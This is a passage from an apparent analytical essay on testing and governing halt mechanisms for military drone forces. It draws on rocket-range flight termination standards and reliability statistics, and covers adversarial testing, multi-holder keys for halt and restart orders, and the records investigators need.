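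After this loss and another accidental termination in 2001, the ranges developed encrypted commands. Tow and Arce (2008) explain in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* that each message identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and includes a counter to expose imitations. In October 2007, a test team used the system to destroy an air-to-air missile in flight. To use encryption, the ranges had to train staff to handle keys and lock up the equipment that held them. The 2025 standard still covers tone receivers, so a buyer can't assume that a system meeting it uses encryption.

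An autonomous flight termination system, like a drone's mission boundary, needs no command link. Software on board compares the vehicle's position and speed with limits the range set beforehand, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. The standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, and specific approval before such a system replaces the radio command. But the system depends on accurate position data and cannot respond to anything commanders learn after launch.

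### The Starship delay

SpaceX's Starship rocket left its planned path on its first full test flight on 20 April 2023, and its autonomous system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023), the American aviation regulator. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk put the delay at nearly a minute.

The investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. The FAA required SpaceX to get a change to its licence before launching again, and to show that it had carried out the actions. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable.

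The software had detected the problem and given the order, but the vehicle did not respond in time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 3 km in a minute, so testers should time a halt from the decision until the weapon is harmless, not just until the receiver acknowledges the order.

### What a reliability of 0.999 takes to prove

RCC 319 requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. If a system works with probability *r* each time, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability *r*ⁿ. Testers therefore need enough trials that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

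0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in all.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Destroying 2,995 rockets to test a receiver is impractical, so the standard treats the reliability requirement as met if designers follow its rules, laboratories test the components under harsher conditions than they should meet in flight, and crews test the whole system before launch. Duplicate equipment also reduces the number of trials needed. Two sets that each work 97% of the time, and share no flaw, have a combined reliability of 99.91%, and showing 97% takes only 99 trials without a failure.

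The figure of 0.999 therefore rests largely on a judgement about the design rules. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, reported about 80 operations with the encrypted system and no failures. By the same formula, that record alone supports a reliability of only about 0.963.

The requirement also covers only missed halts. For accidental terminations, the standard calls for an analysis of any single failure that could cause one, and the vehicle's owner must formally accept the risk to the mission. This makes sense on a range, where a false halt destroys a rocket but a missed halt could kill people in a town. It makes less sense with a crew on board, and NASA (2023) warned that commercially available termination systems lacked the controls against accidental activation that human spaceflight needs. A drone force in an offensive needs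 similar controls.

### Why the figure says nothing about an enemy

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of actual use. But an enemy looks for a condition in which the system fails and creates it at a critical moment. A receiver that accepts replayed orders could pass all 2,995 trials because no tester replayed one, then fail every time an enemy replays an order.

Safety margins have the same limit. RCC 319 requires the command signal to be about 16 times as strong as the receiver needs, in nearly all directions around the vehicle. That margin allows generously for signal fading and ageing parts, but an enemy can build a more powerful jammer.

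Testers can still use the formula for a fixed attack. If a drone obeys 299 halt orders in a row while a particular jammer transmits from 5 km away, they have shown 99% reliability against that jammer at that distance. They need new trials for a stronger or closer jammer.

### A test sequence for a military halt mechanism

A buyer can combine the ranges' methods with tests against a thinking opponent:

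1. State the highest tolerable rates of missed halts and false halts for each phase of a conflict.
2. Send genuine orders while jamming the drones, and time how long each drone takes to become harmless.
3. Have an independent team try to cause both errors by any route it can find.
4. Give that team a drone with its keys loaded, as if the enemy had captured it, and check whether anything inside can halt a second drone or block its orders.
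5. Rehearse with the officers who would really give and receive the order, and include forged orders and officers who do not answer.

False-halt rates need a unit, such as flights or exercises. Suppose the owner will tolerate one false halt in 1,000 flights. Twelve exercises with 250 drones each give 3,000 flights, which is enough to test that rate if each drone's false halts are independent of the others'. But a fault in shared software could stop all 250 drones at once, and the exercises test for that only 12 times. Twelve exercises without such a halt show, at 95% confidence, only that the force avoids one in at least 78% of exercises.

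Jamming tests need space, equipment and people who understand electronic warfare. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational testing office, says that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario and that testers should check computer models against physical results. The report also calls for more open-air range space, including for electronic warfare and unmanned systems. The office's own capacity has shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the Government Accountability Office found the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had ended or merged, but staff also described gaps in electronic warfare expertise. A buyer should therefore ask who ran the jamming tests and with what equipment.

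NASA's encrypted system is a good model for independent review. Tow reports that a separate team checked all the critical software and took part in the system tests. A military team should also attack the mechanism, but failing to find a flaw is only limited evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious flaw and each team has a 50% chance of finding it. If three independent teams find nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls to about 8%. It may fall less if the teams have the same training, because they may overlook the same flaws. Each team's report to the buyer should state how long the team had and what access it received.

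A test order sent during a rehearsal can halt real drones if it is valid for them, as the Global Hawk's loss showed, and an enemy can record it. Exercises should therefore use separate keys that operational drones do not accept. The officers should not know which orders are forged, or they will perform better than they would in war.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, urged Congress to require certification of military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to provide some of this evidence, documenting robustness, human oversight and known ways the system fails. The group also wants people to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence.

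Certification would give a buyer the most leverage before it signs a contract, when the supplier can still change the design. The certified version may differ from the one flown two years later, so the owner should repeat the relevant tests after every change to the receiver, its software or its keys. An operator might be able to cancel a mistaken attack in five seconds, but that is far too little time to call headquarters about a suspicious halt order.

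### Noticing and confirming a false halt

Rocket ranges have no procedure for restarting, because RCC 319 makes termination irrevocable, but a drone force stopped by mistake may still have 250 working aircraft and a battle to fight. DTE&A, a Pentagon testing office, asks in its guidance that systems report cyber incidents and recover lost safety or mission functions, but designers still have to work out the procedure.

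Each drone that halts should report the number of the order it obeyed, or give another reason for stopping, such as a lost link. A computer at headquarters can compare these reports with the list of orders officers have issued and, within seconds, flag any order that isn't on the list. If jamming blocks the reports, headquarters has to treat a sudden silence from many drones as a possible halt and look for them by other means.

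Headquarters must then confirm that nobody authorized to halt the force did so. If five officers can each order a halt, and each has a 60% chance of answering a call within two minutes, there is only an 8% chance that all five will answer in time. Requiring officers to enter each halt order on a shared list before sending it is quicker, because headquarters can check the list instead of making five calls. The list should be sent over a different network from the halt order.

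### Restarting the force

A restart needs stronger checks than a halt. If a forged "resume" order can restart the drones, a genuine halt lasts only until the enemy, or a faction that wants the war to continue, sends one. After a false halt, the owner has to assume that somebody has stolen the halt keys, so it can't trust a resume order that uses the same keys. A halt may have to work within seconds, but officers can take longer to check a resume order because drones that are holding fire or on the ground usually do little harm.

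The closest parallel in RCC 319 is switching off a termination system during flight, after which nobody can stop the vehicle. An automatic switch-off must depend on at least two separate conditions, such as time and altitude. If a radio command switches the system off, no single fault may cause the transmitter to send that command.

A resume order should have its own keys and expiry time. It should also name the halt it cancels, so that an enemy cannot record the order and use it to undo a later halt. More people should have to approve a resume order than a halt order. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures for each key holder.

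| | Halt: any two of three holders | Restart: any four of five holders |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy steals enough keys (1% each) | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 20 million |
| Enough holders are available (90% each) | 97% | 92% |
| Enough holders answer within two minutes (60% each) | 65% | 34% |

The restart is thousands of times harder to forge, but two-thirds of the time the holders will need more than two minutes to approve it. Reloading keys by cable takes longer. At two minutes per drone, even ten crews need 50 minutes to reload 250 drones. Drones still in the air can restart by radio if they already carry a separate key for checking resume orders. Otherwise they have to fly home.

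Whether headquarters should keep checking if a halt was genuine depends on how much harm a mistaken restart would do. Suppose headquarters is 90% sure that the halt was false, and ten more minutes would settle the question. If each minute of a false halt causes a loss of 1, waiting has an expected loss of 9. If restarting against a genuine order would cause a loss of 320, as in the hospital example, waiting avoids an expected loss of 32, so headquarters should wait. If the loss would be only 20, waiting avoids an expected loss of just 2, and the force should restart at once. Even then, the resume order needs full authentication, because otherwise an enemy could send one during a genuine halt.

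A halt that lapses after ten minutes in an offensive is an exception, because the drones restart without an order. Headquarters therefore needs a second kind of halt that does not lapse, for cases such as a hospital on the target list. It should authorise this halt with the more closely guarded renewal key.

Before restarting, the owner should replace the stolen keys or close the channel that carried the false order. Otherwise, the enemy can send another. If the cause is still unknown, the commander can restart a tenth of the drones first. A second false halt would then stop only 25 drones and give investigators another example to study. The enemy might wait for the rest to take off, so a first hour without a false halt doesn't prove that the enemy can no longer send one.

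### Records that show who stopped the force

Good records let investigators identify the cause of a false halt without relying on anyone's memory. After the Global Hawk crash, investigators established that no termination transmitter at Edwards had been operating but that one at Nellis had. RCC 319 requires vehicles to report the received signal strength, the receiver's commands and the state of any automatic shutdown function, which helps investigators tell a radio order from an internal fault.

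A drone should store the complete message that made it halt and the result of the receiver's check. Investigators can then check the signature on a clean computer. If it is valid, someone used the real key, and investigators should look for a thief, a traitor or an officer who failed to enter the order on the list. If it is invalid, the drone obeyed an order it should have rejected, and investigators should examine its chip and software. They also need to know which software each ground station had installed, as the Quantum Systems grounding showed.

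Headquarters should record who approved each halt and restart, and send a copy at once to an organisation outside the chain of command. Otherwise, an insider who stopped the force could edit the only record. If some drones attack after a ceasefire deadline, the government could also use the copy to show a mediator when it sent the halt order and whether anyone later authorised a restart.
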